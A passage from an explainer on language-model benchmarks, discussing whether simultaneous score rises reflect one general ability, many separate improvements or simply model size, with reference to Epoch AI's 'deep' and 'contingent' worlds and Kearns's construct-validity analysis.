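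Many separate causes can therefore produce a jump on every benchmark. Suppose a developer spends six months on 40 unrelated projects, each of which improves a different one of Thomson's 100 abilities by one standard deviation. A typical test draws on about 20 of the improved abilities, and almost every test draws on between 15 and 25. Because the developer releases all the improvements in one model, the scores all rise by 2 to 3.5 standard deviations on the same day.

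How many abilities improved is also a separate question from how many causes there were. Many changes could improve one general ability, and a single change, such as a larger model, could improve many separate abilities. A simultaneous rise in benchmark scores is good evidence against causes that affect only one benchmark, such as a leaked answer key, but much weaker evidence about how many of the remaining possible causes contributed.

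Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, developers can only improve a single ability that underlies all tasks. In the contingent world, abilities improve separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on each ability. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, though they might spend the money even if such training helped with other tasks too.

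### A general factor that may be size

Unlike schoolchildren, language models can be made larger, and larger models do better on almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Construct validity is a psychology term for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

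An invented case shows how size can produce a correlation. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the benchmarks is only

(0.80 − 0.85²)/(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.28.

Most of what looked like a general ability was a difference in size.

Kearns compared three ways of extracting abilities from scores on a public leaderboard of open models. Factor models from psychology leave out model size, so their main factor ends up measuring it. Scaling models from computer science account for size but not for measurement error in the benchmarks, so the abilities they find are hard to interpret and overfit the particular tests. In Kearns's own model, size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores, and the scores include measurement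 error. This model fitted the data better than the factor models, without producing a dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than the scaling models.

If he is right, a rise in the general factor may often be due simply to a larger model. That would agree with Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute plays a large role at the frontier, although both analyses relied heavily on scores from the same leaderboard. Size would not explain a rise between two equally large models. Outsiders often can't check whether two models differ in size, because companies such as Anthropic don't disclose how large their models are.

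Correlations alone can't show whether abilities improve together or separately. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. A developer could run a cleaner test by training two copies of one model, giving one an extra stage of only programming tasks, and comparing them on law, medicine and advanced mathematics. If all three improved about as much as programming did, a single new training stage could credibly explain a jump on every benchmark. If only programming improved, a broad jump would need several changes, or one that acts on many abilities at once.
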